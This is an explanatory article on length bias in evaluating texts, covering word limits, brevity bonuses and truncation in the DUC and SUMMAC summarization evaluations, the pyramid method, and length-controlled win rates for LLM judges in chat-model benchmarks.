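# Length limits and length corrections: from summarization shared tasks to the evaluation of aligned language models

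## Why length distorts comparisons of texts

Length bias in text evaluation is the tendency of a score to rise with the length of a text, whether or not the text is better. It affects comparisons of summarizers, which condense news articles and other documents, and of chat models, which answer users' questions. The organisers of large summarization evaluations encountered it in the early 2000s. It became a problem again in the 2020s, when developers began to rank chat models by having people or other language models choose between two answers.

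The bias is hard to remove because longer texts deserve part of their higher scores. A 200-word summary has room for facts that a 50-word summary must leave out, and a five-paragraph chat answer can deal with exceptions that a one-paragraph answer cannot. A score that rewards content therefore depends on how much a system wrote, as well as on how well it chose what to include and how accurate that content was. Two systems that differ only in how much they write can rank far apart.

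### Shared tasks and preference evaluations

In a shared task, many research groups run their systems on the same inputs and an organiser scores the outputs. Some fields call this a challenge, a benchmark or an evaluation campaign, according to *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021). The most important example here is the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly evaluation of automatic summarization by the US standards agency NIST. DUC ran from 2001 to 2007 and became a track of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) in 2008 (NIST, *Document Understanding Conferences*, 2002). For the 2001 round, 25 groups signed up, NIST released 30 test sets of documents in mid-June, 15 sets of summaries came back by 1 July, and human assessors spent most of July judging them (NIST, *DUC-2001 schedule*). Participation later grew to more than three dozen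 groups (*DUC in context*).

The assessors' main measure from 2001 to 2004 was coverage. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) describes it in detail. Assessors compared each system's summary with a reference summary, which a person had written from the same documents and which was divided into clauses. For each clause, an assessor judged how much of its information the system's summary expressed. From 2002 onwards, they used a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The coverage score was the average over all clauses.

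A preference evaluation scores systems by which of two answers a person or a program prefers, without using a reference. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, a public website of the same name that had collected about 240,000 votes by then. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns which models wrote the answers only after voting (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess (Arena, *FAQ*).

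The simplest measure from such comparisons is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against a baseline. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, computes it over 805 fixed instructions. The evaluated model and the baseline both answer each instruction, and an LLM judge (a language model that decides which answer is better) gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as 100 times the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores exactly 50%.

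### Recall, precision and F1

Automatic scores for summaries usually count the words, or short sequences of words, that a summary shares with a reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the summary captures. Precision is the share of the summary that also occurs in the reference. *Abstractive Summarization of Large Document Collections Using GPT* (2023) illustrates the two with the reference "John really loves data science" and the summary "John loves data science". The summary captures four of the reference's five words, for a recall of 0.8, and all four of its own words match, for a precision of 1.0. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

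F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person has written a 100-word reference summary of a news article about a flood. A program writes a 50-word summary of the same article, and 30 of its words match the reference. Under a looser limit, the program keeps those 50 words and adds 50 more, of which 15 match. These invented counts give the following scores.

| | 50-word summary | 100-word summary |
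|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 30 | 45 |
| Recall | 30/100 = 0.30 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| Precision | 30/50 = 0.60 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Three in five of the program's first 50 words matched the reference, but only three in ten of the rest did. The later words still raised recall by half. Recall also limits how high a short text can score. A 50-word summary can share at most 50 words with the 100-word reference, so even a flawless one cannot exceed 0.50, and a 100-word summary with 51 matches would score higher.

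F1 only partly corrects for length, because useless extra words lower precision but don't always lower F1. The formula is F1 = 2m/(c + r), where m is the number of matching words, c is the length of the summary and r is the length of the reference. Extra words therefore raise F1 whenever the share of them that match is greater than half the current F1. In the flood example, the current F1 is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.20. Ten matches among the 50 added words would have left F1 unchanged, and the actual 15 raised it. A weak system has a low F1 and therefore a low threshold, so it can raise its score by writing more even if most of the new words don't match.

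Real systems show the same trade-off. *An Enhanced MeanSum Method For Generating Hotel Multi-Review Summarizations* (2020) varied a training term that governs summary length and found that recall and precision moved in opposite directions. F1 can also hide large differences in length. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that summaries from the news summarizer GSum were about 40% longer than those from another, GLOBAL, though the two had nearly the same F1 on single words.

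### What longer texts gain in practice

Content scores from human judges also rise with length. In 2001 DUC asked for summaries of document sets at 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and Nenkova found that coverage increased significantly with length. In her figures for 2002, average coverage for ten automatic summarizers was about 0.16 at 50 words, 0.17 at 100 and 0.20 at 200. Two of the ten were simple baselines that copied text from the start of articles. Coverage for the ten human summarizers did not rise with length (0.35, 0.33 and 0.35), though each person's score rests on only five or six summaries.

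A general rise of this kind does little harm to comparisons if every system writes to the same length. *DUC in context* reports that the relative performance of systems in 2001 and 2002 differed little across target lengths. Comparisons become misleading when the systems write to different lengths. In the 2002 results, summarizer 26 scored higher than summarizer 24 at 50 and 200 words, and the two tied at 100. But summarizer 24's score at 200 words (0.22) was higher than summarizer 26's at 50 words (0.21), so comparing those two scores would reverse their order. Nenkova concluded that evaluators should control for the size of the summaries they compare.

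Chat models normally have no target length, and there the differences can be much larger. Dubois and colleagues changed only the instructions given to a version of GPT-4 whose ordinary answers served as AlpacaEval's baseline. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against those answers when told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

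A judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding the information in them or the length itself. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted an answer three times in a row and compared the result with the original. The tripled answer won less than half of the comparisons, whereas answers with more information won more. They concluded that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers carry more information. Tripling an answer is crude padding, though, and easy to notice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two subtler kinds of pair. In one, the longer answer contained added filler; in the other, the shorter answer was an incomplete version of the longer. All five LLM judges correctly preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of the incomplete pairs. On the filler pairs, three of the five still leaned towards the longer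 answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter. Some judges therefore reward padding as well as information, and the balance varies between judges.

People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and twelve LLM judges did so in 64.9% on average. In judgments of overall quality, the gap between judges and people disappeared when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer even where they were no better on safety-related criteria.

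Some measured effects of length are small. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it audited on MT-Bench, a common set of chat questions, but noted that this result came from a single scoring instruction and one way of measuring length differences. The size of the bias evidently depends on the judge, the material and the measure, so it is risky to apply a figure from one evaluation to another.

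### Confounders and mediators

Researchers often speak of a "length confound", but the word has a narrower meaning in causal analysis. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Age is a confounder in a study of whether Alzheimer's disease raises mortality, because age contributes to both. A mediator lies on the path from treatment to outcome. For example, socioeconomic status may affect a person's heart partly through diet. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. Together they make up the total effect, and in the simplest linear models they sum to it exactly.

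When evaluators compare two systems, the treatment is the choice of system and the outcome is the score. Length is ordinarily a mediator, because the system determines the length of its output, which then affects the score. For example, one model produces 400 words where its rival produces 200, and the judge prefers the longer answer. The phrase "length confound" is therefore imprecise, but such usage is common in the literature. Nenkova wrote that uncontrolled size "can confound" coverage comparisons. In their abstract, Dubois and colleagues list the preference for longer outputs among "known confounders" and, a few sentences later, count length difference among the "mediators".

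Length can be a confounder in the strict sense, but only in particular circumstances. If an organiser pools results from a 50-word task and a 400-word task, and one group's system wrote mostly for the longer one, the target length influences both which system wrote a given summary and how well that summary scored. If the question is instead whether length sways judges, length is the treatment and content is a possible confounder, since a writer with more to say produces a text that is both longer and better. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that length and content vary together in their own pairs, so the preference for longer answers in their figures does not isolate an effect of verbosity.

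The distinction matters because the usual advice is to adjust for confounders but not for mediators when estimating a total effect. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) illustrates this with a study in which people who met the recommended level of physical activity had a long-term blood sugar reading 2.7 units lower than those who did not. The difference fell to 1.7 units after adjustment for age, sex and education, and to 1.5 after further adjustment for obesity. If exercise lowers blood sugar partly by reducing weight, 1.5 understates its total effect. If obesity instead keeps people from exercising, 1.5 is the better estimate. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right, and so has to make an assumption about what causes what. Adjusting a model's score for length requires the same kind of assumption.

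### Three ways of dealing with length

Evaluators can control length with a fixed budget, a limit set before the texts are written and applied to every system. Systems know the budget in advance and can plan what to include. NIST used a fixed budget in DUC and truncated longer summaries, cutting off the excess before scoring. NIST's *DUC 2004* explains that this modelled an application with a fixed amount of space for a summary, where text over the limit is unusable and a shorter summary wastes space.

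Another approach, called post hoc length correction, lets systems write as much as they like and adjusts the score statistically afterwards. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate what it would have been with answers of equal length. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, published a ranking that controls for answer length, headers, bold text and lists.

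Evaluators can also compare only texts of similar length, without telling the systems what length to write or adjusting the scores. AdapAlpaca, the variant of AlpacaEval that Hu and colleagues propose, compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. *MeditronFO* (2026), which tests medical versions of open language models against the originals, uses length-matched comparisons to check ordinary win rates. Its version of Apertus-8B won 75.3% of comparisons over all questions but 59.5% where the two answers were of similar length. For the larger Apertus-70B, the win rate fell only slightly, from 89.1% to 85.8%.

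## Word limits, a brevity bonus and truncation, 1998–2004

Large summarization evaluations began setting fixed length limits in 1998. At first the organisers treated length as part of the task, since a summary has to be shorter than its source and a user may want to decide how much shorter. The results then showed that length also affects scores, and between 2002 and 2004 NIST tried three ways of scoring summaries that missed their target length.

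### Fixed and free lengths in SUMMAC

SUMMAC, which the US government completed in May 1998, was the first large evaluation of summarizers that was independent of their developers, according to NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000). Sixteen systems took part. In the two main tasks, each system summarized every document twice, once in at most 10% of the document's length and once with no limit. The organisers intended the summary with no limit to be the best the system could produce, as Firmin and Mani (1998) explain in *Automatic Text Summarization in TIPSTER*.

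*The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports results for documents that were mostly news stories of 300 to 2,700 words, so the 10% limit allowed summaries of 30 to 270 words. In the "adhoc" task, 21 professional information analysts read texts without knowing which were summaries and which were full documents, and decided whether each document was relevant to a given topic. Mani and colleagues timed the decisions and used F1 to compare them with earlier judgments of the full documents.

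| Text shown to the analyst | Seconds per decision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 58.9 | 0.67 |
| Free-length summary | 33.1 | 0.64 |
| 10% summary | 19.8 | 0.53 |
| First 10% of the document | 23.2 | 0.42 |

With free-length summaries, the analysts saved almost half the time, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy with the full documents. With the 10% summaries, they saved two-thirds of the time but were significantly less accurate. Most of the additional mistakes were relevant documents that the analysts rejected, which suggests that the summaries had left out the relevant passages. The last two rows of the table compare texts of about the same length, so the systems' advantage over copying the opening (0.53 against 0.42) must come from their choice of sentences.

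In the categorization task, analysts assigned each document to one of five categories or to none, and the systems were not given the categories in advance. The 10% summaries cut the time per decision from 43.1 to 25.5 seconds, with no significant drop in F1 (0.50 to 0.43). Free-length summaries matched the full documents in accuracy but saved no time. The task was hard even with the full text, so it was a weak test of what a short summary loses. Still, the best length evidently depended on the reader's task.

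Free length also made it harder to interpret differences between systems. In the adhoc task, the free-length summaries from the Carnegie Group and Carnegie Mellon University had an F1 of 0.72, and those from Cornell University and SabIR Research had 0.70. Both scored significantly higher than the system of the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California, at 0.56. The two leading systems' summaries averaged 25% and 30% of the source, far above the fixed limit of 10%. At that limit, none of the differences between systems was significant, though scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 and the systems ranked in much the same order. Extra length may explain part of the lead at free length, but the similar order at 10% suggests that the leading systems also chose better passages.

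A third task used only free-length summaries. Assessors counted how many questions about a topic each summary answered. The least compressed summaries, at 35–40% of the source length, scored highest, but without fixed-length summaries for comparison, nobody could tell how much of this was due to length.

Longer summaries did have a disadvantage in the two main tasks, because they took longer to read. Mani and colleagues plotted accuracy against time for each system. The two most accurate systems were not the fastest, and three others came closer to the ideal combination of speed and accuracy. DUC's assessors judged the summaries directly instead of using them for another task, so the organisers had to control length in some other way.

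### From compression levels to word counts

Planning for DUC began in TIDES, a language technology programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Summarization researchers completed a road map for evaluation in the summer of 2000, and the first round was planned at a meeting that November, according to NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences (DUC)*. Under the road map, systems would summarize single documents and document sets at "specified levels of text compression", according to *DUC in context*. Evaluators would first judge the summaries directly and then phase in tests of their usefulness, like those in SUMMAC, over the following years.

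SUMMAC had set its limit as a percentage of the source, whereas NIST used word counts. Its *Summarization road map* lists fixed lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words for September 2001. *DUC in context* reports that the organisers initially thought users would want to control summary length, and that length was a key factor in system effectiveness that needed investigation. Both reasons for setting lengths concern summarization itself rather than fairness between systems.

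Harman and Over's *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* describes how ten retired information analysts each assembled six sets of about ten documents for the experiment. The analysts wrote a 100-word summary of every document and summaries of each set at all four lengths. Systems had the same assignment. Of the fifteen groups that took part in 2001, eleven summarized single documents and twelve summarized document sets.

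In 2002 NIST kept the 400-word length only for extracts, which were made of whole sentences copied from the documents, and added a ten-word headline for each set. The human writers began with a 200-word summary of the set, then cut and reworded it to reach the shorter lengths (Over and Liggett, 2002, *Introduction to DUC-2002*).

The writers produced a reference at every target length, so a 50-word system summary was scored against a 50-word reference. This removed the ceiling in the flood example above, where a 50-word summary could recall at most half of a 100-word reference. Any remaining rise in scores with length had to have another cause.

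The word counts in these first two years were targets rather than strict limits. NIST's baseline summaries in 2002 could run up to 15 words over the target because the program that made them did not cut sentences short. Other baseline summaries were shorter than the target.

### How assessors measured coverage

Assessors worked in SEE, a program by Chin-Yew Lin of ISI that displayed the summary being evaluated beside the reference. NIST divided the reference into "elementary discourse units", which are roughly clauses, and the system's summary into sentences.

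1. The assessor read the system's summary and answered questions about its grammar, clarity and repetition.
2. For the first clause of the reference, the assessor marked every sentence in the system's summary that expressed at least some of the same facts.
3. The assessor estimated how much of the clause's meaning the marked sentences expressed when taken together. In 2001 the choices were none, hardly any, some, most and all, scored from 0 to 4. From 2002 the program showed the 0-to-1 scale described above as percentages.
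4. The assessor repeated this for the remaining clauses.
5. Finally, the assessor estimated how many of the unmarked sentences were at least relevant to the subject. This estimate did not enter coverage.

Over and Yen (2004), in *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, reproduce a screen from the 2002 judging. According to one clause of the reference, Margaret Thatcher had served for over 11 years, longer than any other British prime minister in the 20th century. According to a sentence in the system's summary, she had become the longest continuously serving prime minister of the century. That sentence omits the 11 years, so the assessor had to decide how much of the clause it covered.

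According to Harman and Over, the organisers chose this laborious method because judges in earlier evaluations had found it easier to decide clause by clause than to make one overall decision. One assessor judged all the summaries of a given document set, so a strict assessor affected every system equally. The 2002 round required 276,697 comparisons between a clause and a sentence.

Over and Liggett report that the assessors complained about the lack of a 50% option and about clauses that were too small to assert anything and so could not match any sentence. Overall, 62% of clauses received a coverage of zero. The figure was about 42% even when a person had written the summary being evaluated, which NIST attributed to real differences in what people chose to include.

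NIST's documents describe coverage as a form of recall. The measure had no counterpart to precision, so an irrelevant sentence did not lower a summary's score, while another relevant one could raise it. Coverage alone therefore gave developers an incentive to submit summaries as long as the organisers would accept.

### What happened when the target changed

Nenkova examined the scores with an analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in a set of scores among several factors and tests whether each factor accounts for more than chance would produce. Her basic model was

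Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is the coverage of summarizer i on document set j, μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the effect of the summarizer, βⱼ is the effect of the document set (some sets are easier than others), and εᵢⱼ is random noise. Target length had a highly significant effect when she added it to the model (p < 0.0001), consistent with the rise in scores described above.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and score among texts whose authors chose the length. NIST assigned the lengths, and the same systems wrote summaries at every length, so differences between systems cannot explain the rise. But the references also got longer with the targets, so the result combines the effect of longer system summaries with that of longer references.

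Six of the systems in 2002 wrote ten-word summaries of document sets as well as longer ones, and their average coverage did not rise steadily with length. The averages, calculated from Nenkova's figures, were 0.19 at 10 words, 0.16 at both 50 and 100, and 0.20 at 200. Coverage also depends on the length of the reference. A ten-word reference has room for little more than the main event, so a ten-word summary that names the event may cover much of it.

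Nenkova's warning about uncontrolled size also applies to comparisons with baselines. One of NIST's baselines in 2002 collected the first sentence of each article in chronological order until it reached the target length. At 200 words it had a coverage of 0.22, higher than all but one of the participating systems achieved at 50 words. Comparing those figures without accounting for length would suggest that almost every system did worse than a trivial program.

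When systems shared a target length, their rankings changed little from one length to another, and Over and Liggett suggested that DUC could use fewer lengths. System 19 had the highest coverage among automatic summarizers at all four lengths. Lower rankings varied more, and the rank correlation between the 50-word and 200-word scores of the ten automatic summarizers in Nenkova's table is about 0.71.

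The baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article changed rank the most, from a tie for fifth place at 50 words to last place at 200. Its coverage stayed at 0.13 or 0.14 throughout, presumably because it took its extra words from that one article and none from the other nine or so in the set. Extra length raised coverage only when a system used it to add something that was also in the reference.

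The target length also affected how well the evaluation could separate good summarizers from poor ones. In 2001 the automatic systems as a group scored significantly higher than the baselines at 200 and 400 words, but not at 50 or 100. People scored significantly higher than both at every length. Nenkova offered two explanations for the systems' weak results at 50 and 100 words. Comparing summaries with a single reference may be too restrictive, because several short summaries of the same articles can be equally acceptable. Or choosing the few most important facts may be so difficult that no system did it consistently well.

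Scores for shorter summaries were also noisier. Calculated from Over and Liggett's 2002 analysis of variance, the typical variation that neither the system nor the document set explained was about 0.20 at 10 words, 0.12 at 50, 0.10 at 100 and 0.08 at 200. A 50-word reference contained only about four clauses, so a changed judgment about one could move the score by as much as 0.25.

Harman and Over measured two sources of this noise separately. When three assessors scored the same summary against the same reference, their highest and lowest scores differed by 47.6% on average at 50 words and by 37.1% at 200. When one assessor used two different references, the average difference was 47.8% of the higher score at 50 words and 42.5% at 200. These differences largely averaged out over many document sets, and the systems kept roughly the same order. However, a very short word limit still requires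 more test material to detect the same difference between two systems.

DUC 2003 reduced the targets to 10 words for single documents and 100 words for document sets. By then NIST had also begun to give credit for summaries shorter than the target.

### The brevity bonus of 2002

Plain coverage gives equal scores to a 100-word summary and a 60-word summary that convey the same facts, although most readers would prefer the shorter one. In 2002 NIST reported a second score, length-adjusted coverage, which Over and Liggett define as

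length-adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

Brevity is 0 if the summary reaches or exceeds the target. Otherwise it is

brevity = (target length − actual length) / target length

A 100-word summary of a single document therefore had a brevity of 0, a 75-word summary 0.25, and an empty file 1. NIST chose the weights itself, whereas later corrections of win rates for chat models use regression to estimate the effect of length from the data.

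The following table applies the formula to the 100-word task. The coverage figures for the person, system 19 and the headline are averages from Nenkova's table for 2002. The headline uses the figure for system 30, the lowest-scoring entry. The lengths are assumed for the example.

| Summary | Words | Coverage | Brevity | Length-adjusted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human summarizer | 100 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.38 |
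| Best automatic system (19) | 100 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Empty file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ten-word headline | 10 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

The headline gets 0.04 for its content (2/3 × 0.06) and 0.30 for its brevity (1/3 × 0.9). It scores well above the best automatic system, and only four of the ten human summarizers would score higher with full-length summaries. The empty file also scores above every automatic system that produced full-length summaries.

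This happens because the bonus is large relative to the coverage that systems could achieve. An empty file scores 1/3, and a full-length summary scores 2/3 of its coverage, so the summary scores higher only if its coverage exceeds 0.5. No automatic system came near that figure. Deleting ten words gains 0.033 for brevity, so it lowers the total score only if those words contributed more than 0.05 of coverage. A summary with a coverage of 0.39 averages 0.039 for every ten words, so if its content were evenly spread, deleting all of it would give the highest score.

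These figures assume that the credit for brevity applied to every clause in the reference, including clauses that the summary did not cover. This seems to follow from the definition, since NIST calculated the adjusted score for each clause and then took the average, and Over and Liggett mention no exception for uncovered clauses. If NIST's software made such an exception, an empty file would have scored 0, and a headline would have received the bonus only on the few clauses it covered.

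The published results do not show which reading is correct. The systems that benefited from the adjustment, system 17 from the University of Montreal and system 30 from the company BBN, were also the two with exceptionally low coverage, at 0.08 and 0.06. Very short summaries could gain under either reading, though they would gain much more if uncovered clauses earned credit. BBN's entry was called "bbn.headln", which suggests that it generated headlines in a task that asked for 100 words. Nothing indicates that either group was trying to exploit the formula.

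Over and Liggett judged that the adjustment seemed to work, in that it rewarded shorter summaries relative to longer ones. They added that the appropriate size of the boost was "application-dependent". This is a serious limitation for a shared ranking, because a single weight of one-third applies the same trade-off between content and length to every user. Someone who scans hundreds of headlines may accept losing some content to save ten words, but an analyst who reads one report on an earthquake may not.

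The formula also gave a bonus to summaries shorter than the target but did not penalize longer ones, whose brevity was set to 0. A system that ignored the limit could therefore still raise its coverage, which had a weight of two-thirds in the adjusted score.

### A different adjustment in 2003

NIST changed the measure the following year. *MEAD ReDUCs* (Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2003) describes a score that rewarded summaries shorter than the target and penalised others. The paper does not give a formula, but it reproduces enough of the official results to rule out the 2002 formula.

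In the task on news events, the baseline that copied the opening of one article had a mean coverage of 0.16 and a length-adjusted coverage of 0.09. The 2002 formula could not have lowered the score below two-thirds of 0.16, or about 0.11, however long the summaries were, so some penalty for length must have reduced it further.

The spread of the scores is a clue to how the new adjustment worked. Under the 2002 formula as published, every clause in a given reference received the same credit for brevity. This credit raised the average but left the differences between clauses unchanged, so the standard deviation of the adjusted scores should always have been two-thirds of the original. In the 2003 results, it fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for the copying baseline (a ratio of 0.58) and from 0.31 to 0.25 (a ratio of 0.81) for system 22, whose summaries averaged only two sentences. The means fell in almost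 exactly the same ratios.

This pattern would arise if NIST multiplied each clause's coverage by a factor that was larger for shorter summaries. A clause with no coverage would then earn nothing, and an empty file would score 0. Other rules might produce similar figures, but the 2003 results are hard to reconcile with a flat bonus for every clause. If the 2002 formula did reward empty files, the 2003 version apparently no longer did.

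The adjustment still affected which system came first. *Performance of a Three-Stage System for Multi-Document Summarization* (Dunlavy, Conroy and colleagues, 2003) ranks the participants by plain coverage, and Radev and colleagues list their adjusted scores. The leading research system in each of the three 100-word tasks was as follows.

| Focus of the summaries | Leader on coverage | Leader on length-adjusted coverage |
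|---|---|---|
| News event | System 13 | System 13 |
| Viewpoint | System 20 | System 10 |
| Question | System 16 | System 23 |

In the viewpoint task, System 10 moved from sixth place among the research systems to first. In the question task, one of NIST's baselines had the highest coverage of any automatic summarizer but fell to fourth after the adjustment. Radev and colleagues reported that their System 23 had the best score in that task, while Dunlavy and colleagues reported that their System 16 was the top system. Both claims were correct for the measure each group used.

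The reversals look less dramatic given how close the leading systems were in coverage. Dunlavy and colleagues tested whether the six highest-ranked automatic summarizers in each task differed in coverage, and obtained p-values of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.92. Differences that small could easily have arisen by chance, and even a modest adjustment for length was enough to change the systems' order.

A fixed limit can encourage concise writing without a bonus, because each word that a system cuts makes room for more content. The system built by Dunlavy and colleagues tended to select long sentences, and a 100-word summary had room for only two or three of them. They therefore had it rank about 300 words of sentences and then shorten them, for instance by removing phrases such as "officials said Wednesday that", so that more sentences would fit. They found one faulty sentence among 91 in the event task,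 and five each among 102 and 113 in the other two.

### Truncation in 2004

DUC 2004 dropped the brevity bonus, and NIST cut off everything beyond the maximum length before scoring. The limit was 75 bytes for a very short summary of one document and 665 bytes for a short summary of a document set. Each character, including spaces and punctuation, counted as one byte.

NIST derived both limits from the human summaries of DUC 2003, after removing their markup. The targets that year had been 10 and 100 words, so the new limits allowed 7.5 and 6.65 characters per word, counting spaces. NIST did not say whether it used an average, a maximum or some other figure. The change came late enough that the 2004 instructions for the people who summarized translated Arabic news still specified about 10 and about 100 words.

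The stated rationale was the fixed-space application described earlier, in which, according to NIST, "the space is there to be used". If a panel on a news page holds 665 characters, for example, a 400-character summary leaves room for another fact, and a 900-character summary is cut off before the end.

Truncation removes the odd results of the 2002 formula. In the worked example above, the empty file would score 0, the headline would keep its coverage of 0.06, and the best automatic system its 0.39. A system gains nothing by exceeding the limit, and gains by stopping early only if it has nothing useful left to add. The organisers have to choose the limit, but they do not have to decide how much coverage ten saved words are worth. Developers know the limit in advance and can plan for it.

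However, the content score does not reward concision below the limit. A system that conveys everything important in 400 characters scores no higher than one that uses all 665 to convey the same facts. In DUC 2004, assessors judged concision separately by estimating how much useless, confusing or repetitive text they would remove from a summary. This was one of seven quality questions that Over and Yen list. Padding could therefore lower a summary's quality rating without changing its content score.

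The official score for most tasks was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a system summary shares with human-written reference summaries. Over and Yen show that NIST set ROUGE to truncate both system and reference summaries at the same number of bytes.

NIST explained why a bonus would be out of place where space is fixed, but not why it chose to model such an application in 2004, after two years of rewarding brevity. It mentioned no fault in the earlier scores. Two explanations fit the record, though both are inferences. Past experience may have played a part, since Over and Liggett had already observed that the right boost depended on the application, and in 2003 the adjustment had reordered systems whose coverage was statistically indistinguishable. The move to automatic scoring may also have been a motive, because a program can cut a text at a given byte without any judgment about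 the value of brevity.

Doubts about the fixed-space model arose almost at once. In May 2004 a working group presented plans for the next three years of DUC in the slides *DUC-05* (Sparck Jones, van Halteren and colleagues, 2004). The group wanted the user's purpose to determine the form of a summary. For example, the head of an emergency relief service might need a line or two about a volcanic eruption, then more detail, drawn from news, maps, emails and medical reports. Such summaries might range from very short to quite long. One unsolved evaluation problem the group listed was how to use ROUGE where fixed-length summaries would be unrealistic.

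## Human scoring under a word limit, 2003–2014

A word limit does not control how many facts a summary contains. One 100-word summary of a strike may convey ten facts and another twenty, so an assessor who has counted them still has to divide by something to get a score. DUC's coverage measure divided by the number of clauses in a single reference. From 2003, researchers at Columbia University and the organisers of another NIST evaluation tried other denominators. Both groups found that assessors could recognise the facts on a list but could not reliably count facts missing from it.

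### Content units and their weights

The Columbia researchers objected to DUC's use of a single reference. Nenkova and Passonneau report in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* that some human summaries in the 2003 results had coverage as low as 0.1, while some automatic summaries reached 0.5. Their alternative, the pyramid method, pools several references and gives more credit for facts that appear in more of them.

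1. Several people summarize the same documents at the same length.
2. An annotator looks for information that recurs in these references. Each piece of shared meaning becomes a "content unit", whatever words express it. A unit is never longer than a clause. Clauses whose content appears in only one reference become units too.
3. Each unit receives a weight equal to the number of references that express it.
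4. The annotator sorts the units into tiers by weight. Few units appear in every reference and many appear in only one, so the tiers form a pyramid.
5. An annotator marks the units that a system's summary expresses and adds up their weights.
6. The score is this total divided by the total for an ideal summary.

For example, four references about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie all reported the official accusation against two Libyans, so this unit had a weight of 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, and the date was a separate unit with a weight of 3.

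An ideal summary takes every unit from the top tier, then every unit from the next, and continues downwards until it reaches a chosen number of units, X. If tier i contains |Tᵢ| units and the lowest tier it needs is j, its total weight is

Max(X) = Σᵢ₌ⱼ₊₁ⁿ i × |Tᵢ| + j × (X − Σᵢ₌ⱼ₊₁ⁿ |Tᵢ|)

Here n is the number of tiers. The first term covers the tiers that the summary includes in full, and the second covers the remaining units, which come from tier j. Several summaries can be ideal. With two units in the top tier and four in the next, there are six equally good ways to fill a four-unit summary.

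The pyramid method needs several references to give stable scores. For a set of articles about Philippine Airlines, summarizer J had the lowest DUC coverage of the three people scored, at 0.10. J also ranked last among four people on a pyramid built from three references, but first on one built from nine. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, measured this instability with ten human summaries for each of three document sets. When two summaries differed clearly on the nine-reference pyramid, scoring them with a single reference reversed their order 8% of the time, while scoring them with four never did. Nenkova and colleagues concluded that four or five references gave the best balance between stable scores and annotation effort.

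### What to divide by

Length comes back in through the choice of X. The Columbia group defined two scores, which differ only in that choice:

original score = total weight / Max(number of units in the summary itself)

modified score = total weight / Max(average number of units in the references)

Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, proposed the original score for summaries "of any length", because they did not believe that a summary has a single ideal size. The score compares a summary with the best possible summary that has the same number of units. Units that appear in no reference have a weight of zero but still count towards that number, so they lower the score and make it behave like precision. The modified score uses the same denominator for every system on a given document set and behaves like recall.

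Passonneau and Nenkova's pyramid for the Philippine Airlines articles shows how much the choice matters. It came from four 100-word references and had two units of weight 4 (the airline's debt and its shutdown), six of weight 3, twelve of weight 2 and fifteen of weight 1. The weights add up to 65, so each reference contained about 16 units on average. An ideal 16-unit summary has a total weight of 2 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 42. The two system summaries in the following table are invented.

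| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Units of weight 4 / 3 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 4 / 5 / 3 |
| Units found in no reference | 0 | 6 |
| Total units | 6 | 20 |
| Total weight | 19 | 33 |
| Ideal weight for that many units | 20 | 50 |
| Original score | 19/20 = 0.95 | 33/50 = 0.66 |
| Modified score | 19/42 = 0.45 | 33/42 = 0.79 |

The short summary ranks higher on the original score because almost all its content is as important as it could be, but the long summary ranks higher on the modified score because it conveys much more of the references' content.

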